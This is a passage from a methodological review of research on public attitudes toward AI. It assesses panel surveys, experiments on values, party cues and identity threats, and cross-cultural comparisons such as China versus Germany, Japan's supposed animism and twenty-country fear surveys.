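Each Pew percentage describes a new sample or a changing group, so it can't show which people changed their minds. Panel studies can show this because they interview the same people more than once. Of the people in the Annenberg survey, 1,241 had answered the same questions four months earlier. Their opposition to new local data centres, which house the computers that run AI, rose by 12.5 percentage points (margin of error 9.0 to 16.1). Their expectations of AI's overall impact on the US hardly changed, with the share expecting a negative impact falling by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error.

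The increase in opposition to data centres was similar in most groups.

| Opposed to new data centres in their area | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% |
| Ages 18–29 | 58% | 70% |
| Ages 65+ | 41% | 57% |
| People who had not used AI in the past month | 53% | 64% |
| Heavy users of AI | 48% | 60% |

Party and age predicted who initially opposed data centres, but not who later turned against them. Republicans shifted against them at least as much as Democrats, despite the president's enthusiasm for AI, and heavy AI users shifted about as much as non-users. Views on AI's overall impact, however, differed more by use than by party. In June and July, 54 per cent of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the US, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. This may be because using AI makes people more optimistic,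 because pessimists avoid it, or both.

The average rating of AI's overall impact stayed stable, but some people's answers changed. Answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.64. If lasting characteristics such as values affected people's answers equally in both waves, they could account for at most about 64 per cent of the variation between people in either wave. The rest would come from real changes of mind and from random error, such as careless answers. Values are only one of many characteristics that change little over four months, so their own share is probably much smaller.

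In *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023) looked for causes of such changes. They surveyed 828 adults twice in a Finnish panel study, using a statistical model that separates differences between people from changes within each person. They studied three psychological needs in connection with new technology: autonomy (feeling in control of one's actions), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Autonomy and relatedness were associated with more positive and less negative attitudes to AI over time.

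They surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in October and November 2022 and again found that fulfilment of these needs was associated with favourable attitudes. The results suggest that attitudes respond to how people experience technology in their own lives, which can change much faster than their values. But people who come to like AI may also start to feel more in control of technology, and two interviews per person are not enough to rule this out.

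### Can an event activate a value?

Supporters of the values explanation can reply that a value may start to affect views of AI when an event makes it relevant. Suppose 40 per cent of people are strongly egalitarian, and this never changes. At first, 30 per cent of egalitarians and 30 per cent of everyone else worry about AI. Then news spreads that AI is making a few people very rich, and worry rises to 60 per cent among egalitarians and 35 per cent among the rest. Overall worry rises from 30 to 45 per cent. Nobody's values have changed, but egalitarianism now predicts who worries, and most of the rise comes from egalitarians.

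This reply is plausible, and the wide party gap on AI and the environment is consistent with it. Americans who had always cared about the environment had little reason to connect that concern with AI until data centres became a political issue. But almost any change in opinion could be explained by the activation of some value, so researchers need to name the value before they look at the results. If an event did activate that value, the gap in opinion between people who hold it strongly and people who don't should widen afterwards.

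As opinion on data centres shifted, the gap between parties narrowed from 18 to 15 points. If the shift had come from environmental values, which are more common among Democrats, the gap should have grown. The shift may instead reflect a value that both parties share, such as the security of one's household, or simply concern about electricity bills. Party is also only a rough measure of environmental values, since many Republicans hold them too.

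A proper test would measure people's values in one wave and their attitudes to AI in every wave, then check whether those values predict whose attitudes change after an event. The Annenberg panel recorded a large change of opinion as it happened, but its published results include no measure of values.

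## Experiments on values, group cues and identity

Surveys compare people who already differ in many ways. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 300 of them strongly egalitarian, and a computer randomly picks half of all participants to read an article about AI. Each half will include about 150 egalitarians, and the halves will also be similar in age, income, knowledge of AI and traits nobody measured. With 500 people in each half, chance alone can easily produce gaps of up to about 6 percentage points. If the readers' views of AI differ from the other half's by much more than that, the article is almost certainly the reason.

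Researchers cannot randomly assign people's values, so they randomise something close to a value, such as what people read, who seems to endorse it, which value an argument appeals to, or whether AI seems to threaten their group. Many also measure participants' values and compare how people with different values react. Only the treatment is random in these studies. If an article makes egalitarians warier of AI and individualists keener on it, the article caused both changes, but the two groups may have reacted differently because of their age, sex or party rather than their values.

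### Trying to change a worldview

The most direct approach is to change people's worldviews and see whether their fears change too. Lord (2018) tried this with 594 UK adults in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*. A randomly chosen 317 read a passage, supposedly from a research report, that described equal treatment as a core British value. Lord then had them write about their own death, because some psychologists think reminders of death make people defend their culture's values. The other 277 read a story about a man who had moved to Britain, then wrote about watching television. Everyone then rated eight risks and answered questions about their worldview.

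The passage did not make people noticeably more egalitarian. On a six-point scale of support for hierarchy, those who read it averaged 3.50, compared with 3.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier pilot with about 100 students had also failed to shift worldviews. The study therefore could not test whether worldviews cause risk perceptions. Worldviews did predict many of the ratings. For example, more hierarchical people worried more about terrorism and less about climate change, but these are correlations, like those found in surveys.

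Lord also looked separately at readers who had found the passage convincing. They were more worried about climate change than the control group, as cultural theory predicts for egalitarians, but they were also more worried about teenage pregnancy, which the theory does not predict. This comparison is weak because the roughly 53 convinced readers were selected for liking an egalitarian message, while the control group was not selected in a similar way. The convinced readers rated all eight risks higher, including cancer and accidents in the home, so they may simply tend to give high ratings.

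If a passage did make people more egalitarian, and changed their ratings of disputed risks but not of cancer, that would be good evidence that worldviews shape fears. But Lord's participants answered everything in one sitting of about 20 minutes, so the study couldn't show how long any change lasted, and AI was not among the eight risks they rated. Lord suggests that worldviews may be too stable to shift in a short online study, and proposes assigning people to clubs with different social structures and following them over time. That would be expensive, but closer to how people acquire worldviews according to cultural theory.

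### Giving people the same information

An easier test is to give people information and check whether those with opposing worldviews then disagree more. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) did this in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, with 1,862 US adults between 14 and 28 December 2006. The study was about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. About 80 per cent of participants had heard little or nothing about it.

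All participants read a short definition of nanotechnology. About 350 of them, chosen at random, also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new medical treatments, and another on possible risks, such as particles that are harmful to breathe in. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

| Average rating | Definition only | Definition and balanced information | Difference |
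|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Both hierarchist and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Without the extra information, communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable than individualists. With it, they were 0.19 points less favourable, so the gap shifted by 0.27 points, while average opinion stayed the same. The gap between hierarchists and egalitarians shifted less (0.17 points), and that shift was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

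These results count against the deficit model, because people who had known little about nanotechnology averaged 2.51 with or without the two paragraphs. Yet among participants who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. The familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease and pornography, which knowing about nanotechnology can't explain. Braman and colleagues concluded that some people, particularly individualists, both like new technology and seek out information about it. The same could be true of AI. But reading two paragraphs is very different from years of learning, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the latter would make people more favourable.

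The experiment also doesn't prove that worldviews caused the split. The gap between white and Black participants widened too, from 0.35 to 0.74 points, a bigger change than for any pair of worldviews. The size of that change is very uncertain, because only about 35 Black participants can have been in the informed group. Braman and colleagues point out that race correlates with worldview, but this could equally mean that some of the apparent effect of worldview comes from race.

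Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that a second nanotechnology experiment by the same team again found that people interpreted arguments in line with their worldviews. It is less clear that AI would divide people in the same way, because there seems to be no well-known equivalent of this experiment for AI. The 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also gave people arguments to read, one for and one against each use of AI, but everyone read both, so there was no uninformed group for comparison.

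An AI version would also be harder to run today than the nanotechnology study was in 2006. Most people have already heard the main arguments about chatbots, so reading another two paragraphs may hardly change their opinions. Researchers could choose a use of AI that few people have thought about, such as scheduling repairs to water pipes. If people with opposing worldviews disagreed more after reading balanced information about it, that would show that such information can create disagreement about AI. To show that the disagreement lasts, researchers would have to ask again weeks later, whereas Braman and colleagues measured opinions immediately after people read the text.

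In related work on how people read politically sensitive statistics, Stagnaro and colleagues cite one independent replication, in Australia, of the claim that numerical skill increases political bias, along with six failed replications and three mixed results. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, argued that one early failure had too few participants to be informative. That objection does not apply to Stagnaro and colleagues' own study, which had twice as many participants as the original. On gun control, the original topic, participants with below-average numerical skill were more biased than the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

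None of these studies repeated the nanotechnology experiment, which tested the effect of information, not numerical skill. One of Stagnaro and colleagues' results even supports the broader theory. People did 9.3 points better when the correct answer suited their politics, and because the researchers randomised which answer was correct, this difference is a causal effect of the match. It fell only to 8.1 points when they controlled for people's prior beliefs about the topic. However, the topics were all political, and none concerned AI.

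### Cues from parties, experts and countries

People also judge an argument by who makes it. In the second nanotechnology experiment, researchers attributed the arguments to fictional experts whose values participants could guess. Participants tended to agree with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever side that expert took. Kahan and Rejeski report that the views of people with different worldviews moved closer together when experts who shared their values appeared on both sides. Public views of AI may therefore depend less on what experts say than on whether a conservative, for example, can see other conservatives among the experts on each side.

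Political parties could have the same effect. To test this, researchers describe one policy to everyone and randomise which party supports it. Ma and Miles (2025) did this in two experiments on a hypothetical US trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. The groups had the same values and knowledge on average, so the party label must have caused the difference.

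If party labels had this effect on an AI policy, that would be the clearest evidence that group cues change attitudes while technical knowledge stays the same. It would not necessarily show blind loyalty, because a party label also carries information. A Democrat who hears that Republicans support an AI bill may reasonably guess that it favours business. Researchers could reduce such guessing by describing the bill in detail.

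Experiments that randomly vary which party is said to support an AI policy still seem to be rare, and correlations can't replace them. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, is a survey of support for four ways of moderating AI output, including to improve safety and reduce bias. Supporters of the Greens in Germany and of the Democrats in the US were more favourable to all four, which the researchers attribute partly to signals from party leaders. But people who care about fairness may have chosen those parties for that reason and would want less biased AI whatever the leaders said.

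*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) is a closer test, involving an AI product. It compared people who received a strong or mild cue that a chatbot was politically biased, and measured how far they still believed a misconception after using it. The main result, given in the title, is that people find a chatbot less persuasive when they see it as biased. This is evidence that politics can affect how far people rely on an AI system, but a person can distrust one chatbot's politics and still think that AI is good for society. The experiment also measured how closely people's party identity was connected to their moral beliefs. Such measures can help researchers check whether committed partisans react more strongly than others.

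Experiments can also remind people of a group they belong to without telling them what its members think. The registered plan for *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* describes an online experiment due to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026. Some participants will be asked to reflect on their economic identity, and then all participants will divide 100 dollars between four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. If the reminder changes how people divide the money, it will show that the identity they have in mind affects which consequences of AI they care about. The reminder could have this effect without changing how favourable they are to AI overall.

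The same methods would work for countries. Researchers could show everyone the same chatbot and tell half that it came from the US and half that it came from China. Pew found that people who view a country favourably tend to trust it to regulate AI, and such an experiment could show whether the country's image causes that trust. Country cues would also be more useful than party cues for comparing societies, because a one-party state has no rival party to vary. Researchers there could still vary whether the government or a private company endorses a product.

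### Arguments that appeal to a value

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether appealing to people's values can persuade them about AI, as it can in politics. In earlier research, American conservatives were more likely to support universal health insurance when the argument was about reducing disease than when it was about fairness.

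Their earlier experiments suggested that conservatives' doubts depend on what the AI does. In one, 502 people were randomly assigned to judge AI that either recommends music or drives a car. The more conservative people were, the more risk they saw in the self-driving car, but conservatism made no difference for the music AI. A general dislike of computers would have appeared in both tasks, so conservatives seem to be reacting to what could go wrong.

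Castelo and Ward then asked 400 Americans to read one of two arguments for AI in healthcare. One was that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, which appeals to purity, a value that conservatives tend to emphasise. The other was that AI would give people fairer access to good care. Conservatives supported healthcare AI about equally after either argument, but the comparison included only 54 conservatives, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Liberals' support was about 0.47 standard deviations lower after the purity argument than after the fairness argument (calculated from the published test statistic).

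A further experiment recruited 200 self-described conservatives, of whom 188 remained after exclusions. The conservative argument now also appealed to tradition and patriotism, describing innovation as the American way. It did no better than an argument about fairness and care, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. A sample of this size can rule out a benefit of more than about 0.3 standard deviations, but not a smaller one.

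This null result shows only that matching the argument to conservative values added nothing. Both groups read an argument in favour of healthcare AI and nobody read a neutral text, so both arguments may have persuaded readers, or neither did. For the same reason, the result for liberals could mean that the fairness argument persuaded them or that the purity argument put them off.

Castelo and Ward suggest that the conservative message might have worked better from a trusted conservative source than in an online survey by university researchers. They also note that conservatives may distrust the companies that make AI, which an argument about disease does not address. Other appeals might suit AI better. A message about freedom could warn against government control of AI, and one about national strength could mention competition with China, which Republicans gave higher priority than Democrats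 in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll. The parties' positions on AI have also reversed since 2021, so Democrats might now be harder to persuade in a new experiment.

Messages can change opinions of AI on average. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. These effects are causal, but they don't necessarily involve values, since people may simply have learned something new about AI. If environmental values were responsible, the same message should have a bigger effect on people who care more about the environment.

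The nanotechnology researchers did find such a difference when they varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Kahan and Rejeski report that when the researchers emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. The pattern reversed when they emphasised monitoring pollution. The researchers also tried a message meant to please everybody, about companies making money by cleaning up the environment, but it did not bring the groups together.

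Some messages also backfired. Emphasising that nanotechnology could protect people from arsenic in water or from biological weapons made nanotechnology seem more dangerous, probably because the message made people anxious. Governments that promote AI as a defence against cyberattacks could have the same problem. These nanotechnology results, like those of Castelo and Ward and of Brodeur and colleagues, come from the United States, and patriotic or religious appeals may have quite different effects elsewhere.

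### AI as a threat to people's identity

If people see AI as a rival to humanity, news of its progress should make them value what it can't do more highly. Santoro and Monin tested this in *The AI Effect* (2023). In their main experiment, as described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated attributes that seem distinctively human, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential.

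This supports only half of the explanation. People may value morality more after reading about AI, but the experiment did not measure whether this made them less favourable to AI or less willing to let it make moral decisions. It also measured opinions immediately after people read the article. In a post, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) asks whether the effect will fade as people get used to AI. If the experiment were repeated today, many people in the control group would already use chatbots, so an article about trees would no longer keep AI out of their minds.

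Another study suggests that direct contact with AI may weaken people's belief in human uniqueness. After using or seeing ChatGPT, participants doubted whether the human mind is unique in its abilities and even in its capacity to feel, according to a summary by the psychologist pilyoung in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. This is compatible with Santoro and Monin, because someone can think that feelings are more essential to being human while becoming less sure that only humans have them.

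Experiments with art test attitudes to what AI produces more directly. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 people judged the same artworks, labelled as made by either a human or an AI. When people thought AI had made a work, they liked it less, considered it less creative and felt less awe. The effect was larger among people who believe that only humans can be creative, as one would expect if they were defending that belief.

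Because the artworks were identical, the label must have caused the lower ratings. It is less certain that it did so by threatening human identity. People might value the effort behind a painting, or object to AI companies training their systems on artists' work. Participants also held their belief in human creativity before the study, so people who hold it may differ from others in their knowledge of AI or love of traditional art. Researchers could test the identity explanation more directly by first persuading a random half of participants that animals can be creative, then checking whether the AI label lowers their ratings less.

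In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 working-age UK participants use generative AI. Using it did not make people feel that their jobs were at greater risk, and it made them more favourable to AI. One would expect the opposite if AI mainly threatened people's identity as workers. However, trying a tool for a few minutes may feel very different from hearing that an employer plans to replace a department. The participants also came from the general workforce, not from one threatened profession. Researchers could better test social identity theory by measuring how strongly translators identify with their work, then telling a random half of them about a new translation system.

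A threat from AI may also change attitudes to other people rather than to AI. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes a study in which people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. A survey with questions only about AI would miss this reaction.

Haslberger and colleagues found experimental evidence that using AI can also change political views. Participants who had used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they did not feel more at risk. Supporting a welfare policy is not the same as holding a lasting value, and the effect of one short experience may fade. Even so, when a survey finds that progressive people are keener on AI, their politics may be partly the result of using it.

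## Comparisons of two or three cultures

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture, so to learn whether culture shapes attitudes to AI, they have to compare people who already belong to different ones. The simplest design compares two or three groups, usually from different countries. The comparison alone doesn't show why the groups differ, but researchers can measure a possible cause in each person and check whether it accounts for the difference.

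This check is called a *mediation test*. Suppose people in country A rate chatbots 1 point higher than people in country B, and also score 0.8 points higher on a scale of how human-like machines seem to them. If, within each country, each extra point on that scale goes with a rating 0.5 points higher, the scale accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of the gap. The other 0.6 points must come from something else. The result would be the same if liking chatbots made people see them as human-like, so a mediation test can more easily count against an explanation than prove one.

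### Control over AI or connection with it

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Cultural psychologists distinguish people with an independent view of themselves, who feel separate from their surroundings and expect to act on them, from people with an interdependent view, who feel connected to their surroundings and expect to adapt. Earlier research found the independent view more often among European Americans, the interdependent view more often among Chinese people, and a mixture among African Americans. Ge and colleagues therefore expected European Americans to want control over AI and Chinese people to want connection with it.

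Participants read about one of six future uses of AI, such as managing a home or protecting wildlife, and described their ideal version of it. They rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5, then chose between nine pairs of descriptions, such as AI with or without feelings. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
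|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to set the terms on which it interacts with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Group membership explained 5 per cent of the variance in the importance of control, 17 per cent for connection and 33 per cent for the nine choices combined. The differences between Chinese and American participants remained among people of similar age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. The Chinese participants rated connection higher than the Americans did but control lower, although they still considered control important. A habit of giving high ratings therefore can't explain the differences. The questions were about an ideal AI, and someone who would like an AI with feelings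 may still expect real AI products to do harm.

Ge and colleagues then found that the ratings of control and connection accounted for about 44 per cent of the gap between Chinese and European American participants on the nine choices. But wanting a connection with AI is almost the same preference as wanting AI that "maintains a personal connection with people", which was one of the nine choices. The result is therefore little evidence of where either preference comes from.

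Ge and colleagues measured the supposed cause, people's view of themselves, only in a pilot study with different participants. Those participants chose one of seven pictures to show how much a person should ideally influence the environment or be influenced by it. European Americans leaned more towards influencing the environment than Chinese people did, by about 0.67 standard deviations. The gap on the nine choices about AI was much larger, about 1.6 standard deviations. Even if people's choice of picture perfectly predicted their preferences about AI within each group, it could account for only about 40 per cent of that gap. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3, it would account for about 13 per cent. One picture question is a crude measure, so the true figure could be higher, but the study leaves most of the gap unexplained.

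### Chatbots as company

*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, published by PsyPost, describes a study in which Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine asked 675 students at a Canadian university how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Students of European descent expected to enjoy talking to a stranger more than talking to a chatbot, by 0.99 standard deviations. Among students of East Asian descent, the difference was 0.23.

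Folk and colleagues surveyed 360 American, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese adults. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than with a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Participants also read a conversation that left one person feeling close to the other party. The researchers told a random half of participants that the other party was a chatbot and the rest that it was human. Americans approved of the friendship 0.60 standard deviations less when it was with a chatbot, but the label made no clear difference to Chinese participants. Japanese participants reacted to the label much as Americans did, so attitudes differ within East Asia.

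Folk and colleagues tested anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, as an explanation. Among the students, a general scale of anthropomorphism did not account for a significant part of the gap in expected enjoyment. A single question about whether robots are conscious accounted for about 11 per cent, but the researchers picked it after the fact. For the adults, they wrote a new scale about technology and registered their prediction in advance. Scores on this scale accounted for part of the gap between Americans and both East Asian groups, even when the analysis included people's exposure to advanced technology. That comparison was uneven, though, because the new scale had eight questions and the measure of exposure had one.

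This result also may not support the values explanation, because anthropomorphism is a belief about what machines are like rather than about what matters. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious may have grown up in a culture that sees minds in many things, or may misunderstand how the program works. Tully and colleagues found that Americans with lower quiz scores were more likely to think AI seemed magical, and a similar misunderstanding could contribute here. Researchers would have to add a test of technical knowledge to the mediation analysis to find out whether it does.

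### Germany and China

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China about 71 things AI might do or cause in the next ten years, with each person rating 15 of them. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants' average overall judgement was about +20 and the Germans' about −12. The Chinese participants also saw more benefit (22 versus 7) and less risk (4 versus 18).

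The two groups also seemed to weigh risks and benefits differently. When German participants rated a development 10 points more beneficial, they typically judged it about 7 points more positively overall, while 10 points more risk lowered their judgement by about 3 points. For Chinese participants, both figures were about 5 points. The Germans gave risk less weight, so this does not explain why they were more negative overall. Most of the gap was unrelated to either rating, since a development rated neutral on both would score about −10 in Germany and +10 in China. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the government, which they did not measure, might explain some of this.

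The difference in weights may be due to chance. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference for benefit is just short of statistical significance and the difference for risk is well short. Brauner and colleagues found a significant difference between the countries in a combined analysis, but that analysis tested whether one group was more positive overall, not whether the weights differed. The German weights are more believable than the Chinese ones because the larger German survey also found that benefits counted about twice as much as risks.

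The samples are too small to support conclusions about particular uses of AI. Each development received only about 11 ratings from German participants and 13 from Chinese participants, and chance could easily produce a gap of almost 50 points between averages of so few ratings. The German participants rated AI increasing social justice as riskier than AI escaping human control, which may reflect who happened to rate each one more than opinion in Germany. With 71 developments and four kinds of rating for each, about 14 of the 284 comparisons would look significant even if the two countries did not differ.

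The overall averages are steadier because each combines hundreds of ratings, but they don't represent the two countries. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. The Chinese sample had 41 women and 16 men, and the German one had 21 women and 29 men. Even among these participants, the size of the gap depended heavily on the questions. The two samples had almost identical scores on the positive half of the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (4.34 in China and 4.32 in Germany).

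### Britain and the Gulf states

*Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, March 2026) compares survey responses from 316 people in the UK and 323 in the Arab Gulf states, collected between late October and mid-December 2023. Participants judged cleaning robots and smart cars with low or high levels of automation. In both groups, people who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, and the correlations were similar (0.46 to 0.67 in the UK and 0.47 to 0.67 in the Gulf).

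Whether British or Gulf participants were more worried depended on the machine. On a six-point scale, British participants were less concerned than Gulf participants about the risks of the less automated cleaning robot (2.60, compared with 3.42), but more concerned about those of the highly automated car (5.16, compared with 4.26). A survey about only one of these machines would have given a misleading picture of which culture is warier of AI. Rahman and colleagues avoided drawing conclusions from such differences, because the groups may use rating scales differently. The British participants were also eight years older on average.

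In Rahman and colleagues' results, people who expected more benefit had fewer ethical concerns on average, but the link between perceived risk and ethical concern was slightly stronger among them, in both cultural groups. This contradicts the paper's claim that expecting benefits weakened the link when mistakes could have serious consequences, and did so somewhat more in the Gulf. The effects were also small, so they are weak evidence of a cultural difference.

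A second study, by Magnus Liebherr and colleagues, compared 281 people from the UK with 281 from the Gulf. Dolan (2026) reports in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* that Gulf participants rated AI's contribution to their well-being higher than British participants did. In both groups, people viewed AI more favourably if they rated themselves as more competent with it or felt more in control of their lives. The measured characteristics explained 31 per cent of the variance in the UK and 47 per cent in the Gulf.

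Those percentages describe differences among British people and among Gulf Arabs, not the gap between the two groups. If both groups felt equally in control, feeling in control could strongly predict attitudes within each group and still explain none of the gap. To explain the gap, Liebherr and colleagues would need to show that the groups differ in competence or control, and that the gap shrinks when they compare people with similar levels of each.

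### Does animism make Japan accept robots?

The most familiar cultural explanation of attitudes to machines concerns religion in Japan. According to Shinto, spirits inhabit living things and objects, and some Buddhist teaching holds that even mountains and rivers can attain Buddhahood. Western religions usually distinguish more sharply between humans and everything else. People who no longer practise these religions may still have absorbed their assumptions. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* explains that this religious background has led many to assume that Japanese people accept and care about robots more than others do.

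The same article cites research in which more people in Japan than in the US believed that robots can feel emotions, which is some evidence that Japanese people are more inclined to see minds in machines. But this doesn't necessarily mean they like robots more. The article also cites a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea had more exposure to robots than people in Western countries but viewed them less positively, possibly because they had more realistic expectations.

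Other studies also suggest that people in Japan do not readily accept robots and AI. In *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan*, Japanese participants gave a robot avatar an average discomfort rating of 4.67, compared with 3.80 for a human. Participants in Dubai gave the avatar 4.10. *Emotional AI in education and toys* (Ho, Mantello and Vuong, 2024) surveyed 2,000 Japanese adults in March 2022 about AI that reads children's emotions. People who worried about privacy were less favourable to such AI in toys, and those who worried about constant monitoring were less favourable to it in schools. Both concerns are also familiar in Western countries.

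Researchers often cite animism without measuring it. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, for example, suggests animism, based on earlier research, as the reason Chinese participants saw a service robot as more human-like than Americans did. Folk and colleagues measured animism and found no difference between Canadian students of East Asian and European descent, although the two groups differed in their attitudes to chatbots. Among adults, Japanese and Chinese participants were more animist than Americans, but animism accounted for part of the gap in attitudes in only some of the analyses that also included other beliefs. Chinese participants were more animist and keener on chatbots than Japanese participants, which fits a link between animism and attitudes but not the idea that Japan is special.

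Japan's use of robots also has a more practical explanation. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* connects it with government support for care robots in a country with an ageing population and too few workers. A care home may buy a robot because it can't find staff, regardless of what its residents believe about spirits.

### One gap, many possible causes

When researchers compare only two countries, any difference between the countries could explain a gap in attitudes equally well. China differs from Germany in individualism, but also in income, government and media. Brauner and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese media present AI as innovative, while German media are more cautious about issues such as privacy. If Chinese people are more favourable to AI, two national averages can't show whether the reason is culture or news coverage.

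People in different countries may also have different products in mind. ChatGPT is not available in China, where the companion chatbot Xiaoice has attracted more than 600 million registered users since 2014. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about one million social media discussions and found that Chinese users tended to treat chatbots as entertainment and were generally positive about them, while American users saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings. This difference could reflect culture, but it could also reflect the products, since companion chatbots are fun and office assistants are useful.

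Knowledge can differ between countries too. Jovančević and colleagues found that their German participants had higher AI literacy than their Serbian ones and more positive attitudes to ChatGPT, and suggested the two were connected. But the Serbian participants were also more authoritarian and more accepting of inequality between groups. The comparison would therefore seem to support the deficit model if it measured only literacy, or the values explanation if it measured only authoritarianism.

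Measuring more characteristics of each person helps researchers account for causes that vary within a country, such as income, familiarity with AI, or trust in the government. It helps much less with national laws and policies, because everyone in a country lives under the same ones.

### Cultural groups within one country

Researchers can hold many national conditions constant by comparing cultural groups within one country. The African American and European American participants in the study by Ge and colleagues live under the same federal government, answered in the same language and have access to much the same AI products. African Americans still rated connection with AI as 0.52 points more important than European Americans did, a difference that national policy can't easily explain. The gap between Chinese people and European Americans was 1.20 points.

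However, this doesn't show that African Americans' and European Americans' views of themselves explain it. In the pilot study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought people should influence their environment. Groups within a country can also differ in income, occupation or experience of discrimination, so comparing them rules out some rival explanations but not all.

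Among the Canadian students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born there did, by 0.25 standard deviations. This is consistent with people gradually absorbing the attitudes of the country they grow up in. But some of the students born abroad may have used companion chatbots before they moved, and families who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

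A more convincing test would combine both designs by measuring anthropomorphism and technical knowledge in the same way among people in China, Chinese Canadians and Canadians of European descent. If anthropomorphism explained the gaps both between the countries and within Canada, among people with similar knowledge, then differences in national policy or media would be a much less likely explanation. Folk and colleagues came close to this, but their main results rest on a single question about robots for the students and on the new technology scale for the adults.

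## Comparisons of national averages with culture scores

Comparing more than two or three countries can help separate culture from other causes, such as income or news coverage. If individualism makes people warier of AI, attitudes should be less favourable in individualist countries, whether rich or poor.

Researchers calculate each country's average attitude toward AI, look up its published score on a cultural dimension, and correlate the two. Each country counts as one case, so a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries provides only 20 cases. Researchers can also account for other differences between countries, such as income, and check whether the culture score still helps predict attitudes.

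### Fear of AI in six occupations

Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. The samples matched each country's population in age and sex. The article first appeared in 2024, so the answers are at least two years old.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have each trait. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

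The researchers predicted that people would fear AI in a job if they thought it lacked the traits the job needs. For each person and job, they counted how many of the eight traits AI could match. For example, if someone thinks a judge needs 90 points of fairness and AI could reach 70, fairness does not count as a match. If the same person thinks a judge needs 40 points of imagination and AI could reach 60, imagination does.

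Fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the US, where the averages were above 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, where they were below 53. Neither group is all Western or all Asian, and incomes differ widely within each. The ranking of jobs by fear varied less between countries. AI judges ranked first or second in all 20 countries, and AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17.

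To check that the countries really differed, Dong and colleagues created 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from the whole survey. The imaginary countries' averages were typically 1 or 2 points from the overall average, depending on the job, compared with about 4 to 6 points for the real countries, so chance can't explain most of the variation.

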